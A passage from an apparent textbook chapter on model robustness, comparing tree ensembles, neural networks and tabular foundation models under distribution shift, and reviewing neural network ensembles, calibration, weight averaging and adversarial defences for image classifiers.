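Both restrictions can reduce accuracy. In Andriushchenko and Hein's tests, ordinary boosted stumps misclassified 1.7% of the twos and sixes, while boosted trees misclassified 0.4%. Robust training raised these errors to 3.0% and 0.7%. The robust stumps were easier to check, but they also had lower robust accuracy, at 90.8% compared with 96.2% for the robust trees.

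## Trees and neural networks on tables when the data change

Tree ensembles do much better when they are not under adversarial attack. They were long the most accurate models for ordinary tables, and they handle useless columns and irregular patterns better than most neural networks trained from scratch. The evidence that trees do better is weaker when a model is applied to a new population. CatBoost, a gradient boosting library, did best in the main comparison, but XGBoost did no better than a good neural network. Tabular foundation models have since overtaken XGBoost in average accuracy on both clean and artificially disturbed tables.

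### Useless columns, rotations and irregular patterns

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared three tree ensembles with four neural networks on 45 datasets. They chose real tables whose columns measure different things, limited the training sets to 10,000 rows and removed missing values. They tried about 400 combinations of settings per dataset, and the trees did better however many combinations they allowed. They left out time series and data that arrive as a stream, so their results don't show what happens when the data change later.

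They then altered the tables to find out why trees did better. Removing the less informative half of the columns barely affected boosted trees, so many columns were nearly useless. Removing such columns brought the plainer networks closer to the trees, while adding columns of pure noise widened the gap. FT-Transformer, a network that uses attention to relate columns to each other, was less affected by useless columns than the plainer networks were.

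A tree can skip any column that doesn't separate the examples. A plain network mixes all the columns from the start and has to learn from limited data which weights should be close to zero.

Another test rotated the tables. A rotation replaces the columns with mixtures of them while keeping the distances between rows the same. For two columns $a$ and $b$, a rotation by 45 degrees gives

$$u=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}$$

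The rule $a>0$ needs one threshold in the original table. After the rotation it becomes $u+v>0$, a diagonal boundary that a tree can only approximate as a staircase, using many tests. A plain network can learn either version equally well because it computes weighted sums. Random rotations reversed the ranking, putting the networks ahead of the trees.

This also helps explain why plain networks struggle with irrelevant columns. A rotation spreads the noise from those columns into all the others, so a learner that does equally well before and after the rotation can't be benefiting from the noise having been separate. Grinsztajn and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, the amount of data such a learner needs grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns.

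The last test smoothed the training targets, replacing each one with a weighted average of the targets of similar rows. Even mild smoothing made the trees much less accurate but hardly affected the networks. The trees had apparently been using irregular details that the networks had never learned.

### No family wins everywhere

The difference between the two families looked less important in a larger comparison. *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues, 2023) tested 19 algorithms on 176 datasets. The table gives the average rank of some of the algorithms, where 1 would mean first place on every dataset. The first column covers the 98 datasets on which nearly all the algorithms ran without memory or time problems.

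| Algorithm | Average rank, 98 datasets | Average rank, 57 datasets with at most 1,250 rows |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 5.50 | 5.37 |
| TabPFN (foundation model) | 5.89 | 4.88 |
| XGBoost | 6.87 | 8.30 |
| ResNet (neural network) | 7.65 | 6.75 |
| Random forest | 8.26 | 7.65 |
| LightGBM (gradient boosting) | 8.46 | 10.00 |
| Linear model | 12.18 | 10.21 |

Nearly every algorithm came first on at least one dataset and last on another. On about a third of the datasets, tuning CatBoost or ResNet improved accuracy more than choosing between boosted trees and networks did. TabPFN came close to CatBoost even though it used at most 3,000 training rows per dataset.

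Boosted trees tended to do better on larger datasets and on irregular ones, such as those with skewed columns or many extreme values. The result for irregular datasets fits the earlier point that a tree's splits depend only on the order of the values. These rankings are based on clean accuracy, so they don't show which model would perform best on a new population.

### Accuracy for the worst-served group

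A model can be accurate on average and still do badly for some groups. Suppose it is right for 90% of a group that makes up four fifths of the population and for 70% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 86%, but its worst-group accuracy is 70%. If only the proportions of the groups change, overall accuracy can fall towards 70% but not below it. High worst-group accuracy therefore protects against this kind of distribution shift.

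Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022), in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, compared tree ensembles with methods designed to improve worst-group accuracy or fairness. They used eight datasets on subjects such as income, diabetes and credit risk, and divided each into four groups by two attributes, usually race and sex. They trained more than 340,000 model configurations.

Many of the specialised methods train a neural network to do well on the hardest part of the data instead of on average. One version minimises

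$$\max_{q}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\,\ell_i\qquad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le q_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha N},\quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i=1$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $q_i$ is its weight. With 1,000 examples and $\alpha=0.1$, no weight can exceed 1/100, so the maximum is the average loss on the 100 worst examples. Some of these may simply have wrong labels, a problem that AdaBoost shares.

The tree ensembles, with ordinary training, matched or beat the specialised methods. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost had significantly higher overall and worst-group accuracy than the worst-case methods. Other methods had higher worst-group accuracy than the trees on only two datasets, and neither difference was statistically significant. One of those two methods was a fairness procedure built on boosted trees.

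Choosing a network by its worst-case loss was also risky, because some networks with a good worst-case loss had low accuracy, including for the worst-served group. The trees did well on both measures and trained much faster. On the largest dataset, about 12,000 XGBoost models took one day on one ordinary processor, while 3,250 networks trained with one worst-case method took 58 days on one graphics processor.

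Gardner and colleagues think the trees' high worst-group accuracy probably follows from their high overall accuracy. The two measures had a median correlation of 0.87 across datasets and algorithms. However, the worst-case methods need a model whose output changes smoothly, and the researchers used them only with plain networks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the model.

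### New schools, hospitals and regions

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt then tested how models perform on populations missing from their training data. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) compares 19 methods on 15 tasks with two possible answers. Each task leaves one kind of case out of training, such as patients with a different type of insurance or people from another region.

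The table gives accuracy inside the training population, then outside it. The second column shows the accuracy of always predicting the answer that was more common in the training population, calculated from the published shares of each answer.

| Task, and what differs outside | Always the commoner answer | CatBoost | XGBoost | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (length of hospital stay) | 98.8% → 92.5% | 98.8% → 92.5% | 98.8% → 92.5% | 98.8% → 92.5% |
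| Late loan payment (credit-risk score) | 74.5% → 43.1% | 72.7% → 58.2% | 74.5% → 43.1% | 74.5% → 43.1% |
| Public health insurance (disability) | 77.6% → 36.4% | 81.4% → 69.0% | 80.5% → 66.1% | 80.7% → 66.2% |
| High blood pressure (body-mass index) | 59.8% → 41.6% | 67.0% → 59.9% | 67.1% → 58.8% | 66.6% → 60.4% |
| Income (region) | 67.9% → 60.2% | 83.2% → 81.4% | 82.1% → 79.2% | 82.5% → 81.8% |
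| Low college completion rate (type of college) | 87.3% → 68.9% | 95.7% → 88.5% | 94.2% → 83.0% | 94.8% → 85.9% |

Some of these drops are weak evidence of what the models learned. Only 1.2% of patients in the familiar sepsis data had the condition, compared with 7.5% in the outside data. A model that predicts "no sepsis" for everyone loses 6.3 points of accuracy for that reason alone, and almost every method in the study scored exactly the same as such a model. On the loan task, XGBoost and most of the networks also scored the same as a model that gives every case the same answer.

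CatBoost had the highest accuracy outside the training population on six of the 15 tasks and tied for the highest on three more. On average, its accuracy there was 99.4% of the best that any method achieved, compared with 96.4% for XGBoost and 96.1% for a plain network. Much of this lead comes from the loan task. Without it, XGBoost's average rises to 98.0%.

FT-Transformer averaged 96.8% on 13 tasks, compared with 96.0% for XGBoost on the same tasks. It could not run on the other two, which were intensive-care tasks with more than 1,000 columns. These results favour CatBoost more than tree ensembles in general. Gardner and colleagues chose many of the shifts partly because they reduced the accuracy of XGBoost or LightGBM, which may have put those two at a disadvantage.

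In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rose together, with a correlation of 0.81 across all tasks and methods. This resembles the "accuracy on the line" pattern for images, although some of the correlation arises because some tasks are easier than others both in and out of distribution. In-distribution accuracy and the change in the share of each label together explained 99% of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy.

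Gardner and colleagues also tested methods designed to work on new populations, many of which look for patterns that hold across several known groups. They concluded that these methods can reduce the drop in accuracy, but only by lowering accuracy on the training population.

Even that comparison may be too favourable to these methods, because seven of them could not practically run on a tutoring task with about 700 schools, where accuracy fell most, while the ordinary models' averages include it. On the nine tasks that these methods could run, a plain network's accuracy fell from 83.5% inside to 79.5% outside. Group DRO, which trains for the worst group, fell from 83.2% to 79.1%, and invariant risk minimisation fell from 80.0% to 74.9%. The plain network was more accurate both inside and outside, and its average drop was slightly smaller. CatBoost was more accurate than all of them, at 85.3%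 inside and 81.8% outside.

### Tabular foundation models on disturbed data

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN v2 with XGBoost on 49 classification datasets. It perturbed the data in eight ways and retrained XGBoost each time, while TabPFN needed no retraining.

| Disturbance | TabPFN accuracy | XGBoost accuracy | TabPFN's loss (points) | XGBoost's loss (points) |
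|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 82.8% | – | – |
| Extra noisy rows | 84.5% | 82.1% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Wrong labels on central rows | 82.8% | 78.2% | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| A mislabelled row at the centre of a class | 85.5% | 82.7% | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wrong labels near the boundary between classes | 84.3% | 81.9% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Cube-root rescaling | 84.8% | 82.8% | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Exponential rescaling (48 datasets) | 81.0% | 79.6% | 4.4 | 3.2 |
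| Ranks instead of values | 75.6% | 73.7% | 9.8 | 9.1 |
| Main patterns shrunk, minor ones enlarged | 79.6% | 75.8% | 5.8 | 7.0 |

TabPFN had higher average accuracy than XGBoost in every row, but it lost more accuracy under five of the eight disturbances. Its lead is uncertain for the rank disturbance, where the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 points in XGBoost's favour to 5.1 points in TabPFN's.

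The central rows are those closest, on average, to the other rows. TabPFN's predictions resemble a vote among the labelled rows most similar to the new one, so wrong labels on central rows can affect many predictions. When Biloš and colleagues made one late layer of the network give every labelled row equal weight, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, about the same as always choosing the most common class. Wrong labels on central rows still hurt XGBoost more than TabPFN.

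The rank disturbance replaces each value with its position in its column, so the values 3, 10 and 500 become 1, 2 and 3. This keeps the order of the values, so XGBoost's loss of 9.1 points is surprising. The loss is probably because the ranks of the labelled and new rows were not comparable. If each set was ranked separately, a middle value would be about 400th among 800 labelled rows but 100th among 200 new ones.

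In a test on 24 datasets, Mitra, another foundation model, lost only 0.4 points under this disturbance, while TabPFN lost 8.0. Biloš and colleagues attribute Mitra's smaller loss to its first processing step, which converts values to quantiles (their relative positions in the column). The weakness therefore seems to depend on how a model prepares its data, so other foundation models may not have it.

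The last disturbance ranks directions in the data by how much the rows vary along them, then shrinks the variation tenfold along the top quarter and enlarges it tenfold along the rest. Each new column then mixes the old ones. This may be partly why XGBoost lost more, since trees handled rotated tables badly.

All eight disturbances are artificial. Most add errors to the labelled rows or change the scale of the columns, so doing well on them is not evidence that a model will work in a new hospital or region.

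### Searching for tables that defeat XGBoost

Lopez-Rincon, Kononova and Tonda (2026), in *Evolutionary Adversarial Dataset Generation Uncovers Issues in XGBoost*, searched for whole datasets that XGBoost could not learn, instead of altering single inputs. Their program starts with random formulas, uses each to generate a table of 200 rows, and trains XGBoost and a support vector machine on each table. It then keeps and varies the formulas whose tables XGBoost predicts badly but the support vector machine predicts well. Requiring the support vector machine to succeed rules out tables that are impossible to learn.

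The search found a very simple formula:

$$y=-0.000135\,\cos(x_3)$$

XGBoost predicted the same number for every row. The support vector machine, which rescaled the targets before training, explained about 97% of the variation.

The cause was a fixed threshold in XGBoost's code, which rejects any split that improves the loss by 0.000001 or less, even if the user sets the minimum improvement to zero. With 160 training rows, the total squared error of this formula's values around their average is only about 0.00000006, so no split can pass the threshold.

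Changing the units of the target could cause the same failure. If someone records distances in kilometres instead of metres, every target becomes 1,000 times smaller and every squared error a million times smaller. Rescaling the targets before training fixed the problem, and XGBoost then explained at least 99.3% of the variation in every test.

LightGBM and a widely used random forest library did not have this problem, so it comes from XGBoost's code, not from boosting. After fixing the scale, Lopez-Rincon and colleagues found minimal differences between XGBoost and the support vector machine on formulas of similar length. The two models differed more on longer formulas, but those formulas were too complicated to interpret. The researchers reported the fault to XGBoost's developers, who were correcting it in November 2026.

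### Which older conclusions about trees still hold

Boosted trees are no longer generally the most accurate choice for tables, but they remain close on some kinds of data. On 16 datasets with category columns, such as occupation or product type, Biloš and colleagues measured average accuracies of 78.9% for TabICLv2 and 77.4% for TabPFN, both foundation models, and 77.3% for XGBoost and 76.7% for CatBoost, both boosted trees. The study did not cover very large tables, where boosted trees still have an advantage because it becomes impractical for the foundation models to read all the labelled rows for each prediction.

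Trees are still insensitive to the scale of their input columns, but anyone using an affected version of XGBoost to predict very small numbers should rescale those targets first.

The explanation for why plain networks struggle with useless columns also holds, but it may not apply to foundation models. Biloš and colleagues added noise as rows, not columns, so they did not test this weakness.

Tree ensembles also remain a strong default that needs little compute when some groups are at risk of poor predictions. For new populations, CatBoost has the best record among the methods in TableShift. Neither of the comparisons by Gardner and colleagues included a tabular foundation model, so it is unclear from them whether the newer models' higher average accuracy carries over to the group with the least accurate predictions or to a new population.

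## Ensembles of neural networks

Averaging the predictions of several neural networks improves accuracy and makes confidence estimates more realistic, even on corrupted images. However, a single better network can often provide much the same benefits, and averaging alone offers little protection against deliberate attacks. Combining networks helps more when they have learned from different data or when one of them is already robust.

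### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble trains several neural networks separately on the same task and averages their predicted probabilities. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed it as an easy way to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. The networks usually share one design, but each starts from different random weights and receives the training examples in a different order. This is enough to make them differ, because training can end at many different solutions.

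Random forests also give each tree a different bootstrap sample. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this with neural networks and got worse results, probably because a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples and deep networks benefit from more data. Each member of a deep ensemble therefore trains on the whole training set.

On ImageNet, a single network misclassified 22.2% of the test images, two networks 20.5%, five 19.1% and ten 18.7%. The second network reduced the error by 1.7 percentage points, while the last five together reduced it by only 0.4. As with forests, averaging can't remove the mistakes that all the members share. Ten networks also need ten times the computation and storage of one.

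The researchers also showed pictures of letters to networks that had learned only digits. No answer could be correct, so a good model should have assigned low confidence to every digit. The ensemble's uncertainty on the letters rose as the researchers added networks. Averaging many predictions from one network with dropout left on requires less computation, but this method still classified some letters as digits with high confidence.

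### Confidence on corrupted images

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the predictions that it makes with 80% confidence, for example, about 80% should be correct. A common way to measure this is to sort predictions into groups by confidence and calculate

$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_s \frac{n_s}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_s-\text{confidence}_s\big|$$

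where $n_s$ of the $n$ predictions are in group $s$. If half the predictions have 90% confidence but only 80% accuracy, and the other half have 60% for both, the calibration error is 5 percentage points.

Calibration matters when the data change, although it is different from robust accuracy. A hospital can use a model's confidence to decide which cases to send to a doctor only if the model is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong.

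*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared several methods on images with 16 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Ensembles of ten networks had the highest accuracy on the corrupted images. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points. The median describes a typical corruption, and a quarter of the corruptions had errors above the upper quartile.

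| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| One network, confidence rescaled | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout during prediction | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Rescaling divides a network's raw scores by a constant that the developer chooses using clean held-out images. It worked well on clean and slightly corrupted images, but the constant that suited those clean images was a poor choice for heavily corrupted ones. The ensemble's advantage was largest on the most harmful corruptions. The first five networks provided most of the benefit, although ensembles of up to 50 did slightly better.

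The results were less clear on a table of 37 million online adverts, where the task was to predict clicks. Ovadia and colleagues simulated a shift by randomly replacing values in the category columns. The ensemble ranked the adverts best for most levels of shift, but its median calibration error was 10.0 points, slightly worse than the single network's 9.7.

Ensembles can also remain badly overconfident. One test on bacterial DNA included 60 kinds of bacteria that were absent from the training data. Ensembles did best, yet fewer than 65% of the predictions they made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

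### Could one larger network do the same?

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that a single network can provide the same benefits as an ensemble if it is as accurate on clean data. They compared ensembles of four networks with 137 single networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet, using the measure of effective robustness described earlier. The ensembles were more accurate than their members on shifted images, but only by as much as their higher clean accuracy predicted. The lines relating clean accuracy to shifted accuracy were nearly identical for ensembles and single networks. This result also held for ensembles that combined networks of different designs.

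They also looked at individual images. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and one wider network had almost the same Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities:

$$\text{Brier score}=\sum_{c}\big(p_c-t_c\big)^2$$

Here $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$, and $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For this score, the gain from averaging is exactly the members' disagreement:

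$$\text{ensemble's score}=\text{members' average score}-\text{variance of their predictions}$$

Suppose that, in a problem with two classes, one network gives the correct class a probability of 90% and another gives it 50%. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. An ensemble that averages their predictions gives the correct class 70% and scores 0.18. This is lower than the average score by 0.08, which is the variance of the two predictions, added over both classes.

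The ensemble and the wider network tended to improve on a single ResNet-18 for the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on a newer set of similar photographs. Abe and colleagues conclude that disagreement within an ensemble mostly shows where a larger network would do better.

Members of an ensemble disagree more on unfamiliar images, but their individual predictions are also less confident. When Abe and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the members were equally uncertain, the amount of disagreement was almost the same. This weakens another argument for ensembles, that disagreement is a special warning of unfamiliar data.

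Ovadia and colleagues, by contrast, had earlier found that larger single networks were no more accurate or better calibrated under medium or severe corruption. They doubled the number of filters, which gives roughly four times as many weights. The results may be compatible, because Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks of similar clean accuracy, and widening a network does not guarantee that accuracy. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training one network to match an ensemble can be difficult. For a developer who already has a good training recipe, running it five times may be easier.

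There is also some theory behind the comparison. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied a simplified network that computes

$$h(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\theta_i\,\phi(\omega_i,x)$$

The features $\phi(\omega_i,x)$ are random and stay fixed, so training changes only the weights $\theta_i$. If there are more features than training examples, each model can fit every example exactly. Dern and colleagues proved that the average of infinitely many such models gives the same predictions as one model with infinitely many features. A finite ensemble is also close to a single model with the same total number of weights. When there are fewer features than examples, averaging instead makes the predictions smoother.

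Real networks also learn their features, so the proof does not cover them, though experiments on house prices showed a similar but weaker pattern. The result also does not carry over directly to random forests. Abe and colleagues say their own findings do not either, and they expect those findings to depend on the ensemble members being large enough to fit the training data.

### Averaging the weights of two networks

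Combining networks can do more when they have learned from different data. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, started with CLIP, the image-and-text model mentioned earlier, which can classify photographs without training on a particular task. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet made it much more accurate there but less accurate on other kinds of images. The researchers then averaged the original weights $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$:

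$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, each weight is halfway between its old and new values. The result is one network, so it takes no more computation to use than either original. The table gives its accuracy on ImageNet and on five shifted test sets, which include sketches, paintings and objects in unusual scenes:

| Network | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
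|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| CLIP after fine-tuning | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of the two sets of weights | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Fine-tuning alone raised accuracy by 9.6 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 4.8 points on the shifted sets. Averaging the weights kept the ImageNet gain and raised accuracy on the shifted sets above its level before fine-tuning. The method also improved accuracy on six other shifts, including by 3.5 points on satellite images from new places and times and by 6.2 points on wildlife photographs. Accuracy on the corresponding familiar data never fell by more than 0.3 points.

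Averaging weights would not work with two networks trained separately from random weights. One network might use its first internal unit to detect ears and its second to detect wheels, while the other does the reverse. Both networks may work well, but averaging their weights produces two units that each detect a mixture of ears and wheels. A fine-tuned network starts from the original network's weights, so its units probably still have similar roles to those in the original.

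If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two networks' raw scores. In this case, Wortsman and colleagues found that each network tended to be more confident on the data it handled better. The original CLIP was more confident on most of the shifted sets, and the fine-tuned network on ImageNet. When the two disagreed, the averaged prediction therefore tended to match that of the more accurate network.

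Weight averaging also makes the choice of training settings less risky. Two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy under distribution shift differed by as much as 8 points. A developer who looked only at ImageNet could easily have chosen the worse rate. These tests covered natural shifts and did not measure robustness to attacks.

### Why attacks defeat a plain average

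Suppose three networks choose between two classes, and each gives the correct class a probability of 95%. An attacker alters the input so that the first network gives the correct class only 5%. If the other two still give it 90%, the average is 62% and the ensemble is right. If the attack transfers to the other two and lowers their probabilities to 40%, the average is 28% and the ensemble is wrong.

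Adversarial examples often transfer between networks because separately trained networks learn many of the same fragile patterns. An attacker with access to the whole ensemble does not need transfer. The members' average output has a gradient, just as a single network's output does, so the attacker can use projected gradient descent to search for an alteration that fools the members together.

Combining different defences can fail for the same reason. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three combined defences on 100 randomly chosen images from each dataset, discarding any that the model misclassified. One of the defences, feature squeezing, classifies the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a copy blurred to remove isolated pixels. It rejects the image if the three predictions differ too much. Reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels,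 and blurring removes large changes to a few, so each step should remove changes that the other misses.

The original developers had reported that feature squeezing detected attacks with 99.74% accuracy on a test set that was half clean and half attacked. He and colleagues then designed attacks that took the defence into account, which the earlier attacks had not done. On CIFAR-10, an attack on the unprotected network needed an average Euclidean change of 0.214. Reducing the colours raised this to 0.945, which was still hard to see. Blurring gave no protection, with an average change of 0.205. The combined defence was not much stronger than colour reduction alone.

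Combining three independently developed attack detectors gave a similar result, since fooling all three took only slightly larger changes to the input than fooling the strongest one. Warren He and colleagues found that examples designed to beat one defence often beat others too, which may explain why adding more defences helped so little.

### Training networks to fail differently

If adversarial examples transfer between members, a developer can train the members together so that they have different weaknesses. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) does this with a method called ADP, which makes the members differ on which wrong answer is the most likely after the right one. ADP doesn't make them differ on the right answer, since that would lower clean accuracy.

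For each training image, ADP takes a member's probabilities for all the wrong classes and rescales them to a vector of length 1. If these vectors are the columns of a matrix $M$, the ensemble's diversity is

$$\det\big(M^\top M\big)$$

With two members, this equals $1-\cos^2\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between their vectors. It is 0 if both networks distribute probability among the wrong classes in the same proportions. It is 1 if, for a photograph of a dog, one network assigns all its probability for wrong classes to "cat" and the other assigns all of it to "truck". An alteration that shifts the first network's prediction towards "cat" is then less likely to shift the second's the same way.

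During training, ADP rewards an ensemble both for diversity among its members and for being less than fully confident. Pang and colleagues proved that the diversity reward has no effect on its own. The best solution would then be for every member to give the correct class a probability of 100%, which leaves no probability for the members to divide differently among the wrong classes.

Other methods work on the attacks more directly:

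- DVERGE trains each network on adversarial examples made from the other networks, as *Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries* (2021) describes.
- TRS makes the networks' loss gradients point in different directions, so that a step that harms one is less likely to harm another. It also keeps the gradients small, which makes each network smoother.
- iGAT attacks the whole ensemble during training and divides the resulting examples among the members. It can be added to ADP or DVERGE.

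Deng and Mu, in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023), developed iGAT and compared these methods using ensembles of eight small networks. The table gives clean accuracy, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a limit of 8/255:

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRS | 83.15% | 9.10% | 58.18% | 6.32% |
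| ADP | 82.14% | 35.53% | 60.46% | 17.37% |
| ADP with iGAT | 84.96% | 40.36% | 60.17% | 17.88% |
| DVERGE | 85.12% | 39.20% | 63.09% | 17.27% |
| DVERGE with iGAT | 85.48% | 39.48% | 63.14% | 18.59% |

On CIFAR-10, adding iGAT to ADP improved both clean and robust accuracy. The improvement for DVERGE was much smaller. Deng and Mu report gains of up to 17%, which is the relative increase in ADP's accuracy under projected gradient descent, from 39.63% to 46.27% (6.6 percentage points).

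iGAT usually gives each difficult example to one of the networks that handle it best. With eight networks, the best one receives it about half the time. When Deng and Mu tested this rule and two alternatives with ADP, accuracy under projected gradient descent was 46.25% with their rule, 42.60% when they assigned examples at random and 41.31% when they favoured the worst network. A few members that are very sure of the correct answer may be enough to make the average right.

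None of these ensembles is very robust by the standards of single networks. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network from 2018 mentioned earlier, with a robust accuracy of 44.04%, beats every ensemble in the table on both measures. It is also much larger than any single ensemble member, so this does not show that an ensemble is worse than a single network of the same total size. Deng and Mu prove that, under certain assumptions, averaging two networks reduces errors on hard pairs of similar images, but they compare the two-network ensemble with one network of the same kind, not with a larger one.

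An ensemble's measured robustness also depends on the attack. TRS classified 39.21% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under a black-box attack but 9.10% under AutoAttack. Even AutoAttack is not designed for a particular defence. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that Pang and colleagues had tested ADP mainly with white-box attacks and not with a black-box attack that trains its own substitute for the defended model.

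### Mixing an accurate network with a robust one

Instead of making several similar networks more diverse, a developer can combine an ordinary network, which is accurate but fragile, with an adversarially trained one:

$$p(x)=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{accurate}}(x)+\alpha\,p_{\text{robust}}(x)$$

Each $p$ is a list of class probabilities. Under attack, the ordinary network may give a wrong class a probability of 100%. The mixture still gives the right answer if the robust network's probability for the correct class exceeds its probability for any other class by more than

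$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=0.6$, the robust network needs a lead of about 67 percentage points. If it gives the correct class 85% and the attacker's class 10%, the mixture gives them 51% and 46%, so the attack fails. If the robust network gives them 70% and 20%, the mixture gives them 42% and 52%, and the attack succeeds. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 or less, no lead guarantees that the robust network outweighs the ordinary one.

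The same threshold determines when the ordinary network can correct the robust one on a clean image. Suppose the image shows a dog, and the robust network assigns 45% to "cat" and 35% to "dog", while the ordinary network assigns 98% to "dog". The mixture then assigns 60% to "dog" and less than 29% to "cat". The ordinary network can correct the error because the robust network made it with low confidence.

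Mixing therefore works well if the robust network is more confident when it is right under attack than when it is wrong on clean images. The threshold can then lie between these two confidence levels, so the ordinary network's prediction replaces many of the robust network's errors but few of its correct answers. If the robust network is equally confident in both cases, changing $\alpha$ only trades clean accuracy against robust accuracy.

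MixedNUTS, the combined classifier mentioned earlier, uses this general approach. Bunzel gives its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 95.23%, slightly higher than the 94.78% of the ordinary network from the opening example. This is only 0.11 points below the ordinary score that Bunzel uses for its design, although that score comes from a related network. Mixing can therefore recover much of the clean accuracy lost through adversarial training, but the developer has to train and run two networks, and the robust one must already exist.

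### A randomised ensemble that misled AutoAttack

Ensembles can also make robustness harder to measure. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) studied a defence that looked far better than it was. The defence put a small network, of a type normally used to remove noise from images, in front of a classifier that was already trained. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa then trained only the small network on attacked images, with a small learning rate and for at most one pass through the data.

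The combined network kept the classifier's clean accuracy, and a standard attack with 50 steps and five restarts barely affected it. This apparent robustness came from gradient masking, which was surprising because every part of the network had a normal gradient. An attack that replaced the misleading gradient with an approximation succeeded almost every time.

Black-box attacks partly succeeded against a single network of this kind, so the researchers built an ensemble of three and used one at random to answer each query. A black-box attacker then can't tell whether a different output came from a change to the image or from a switch between networks.

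An ensemble with small networks in front of adversarially trained classifiers reached 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, far above the best credible result for any single network. An adaptive attack reduced its accuracy to 18.2%. Ensembles whose classifiers were trained without adversarial training had almost no accuracy under adaptive attacks.

RobustBench does not accept randomised models, but a developer can still run AutoAttack on one. AutoAttack then shows an easily missed warning and recommends its version for randomised models. That version contains only gradient attacks, which masked gradients can defeat. Boytsov and colleagues also note that a network can become random by accident, for example if a developer forgets to turn off dropout before testing.
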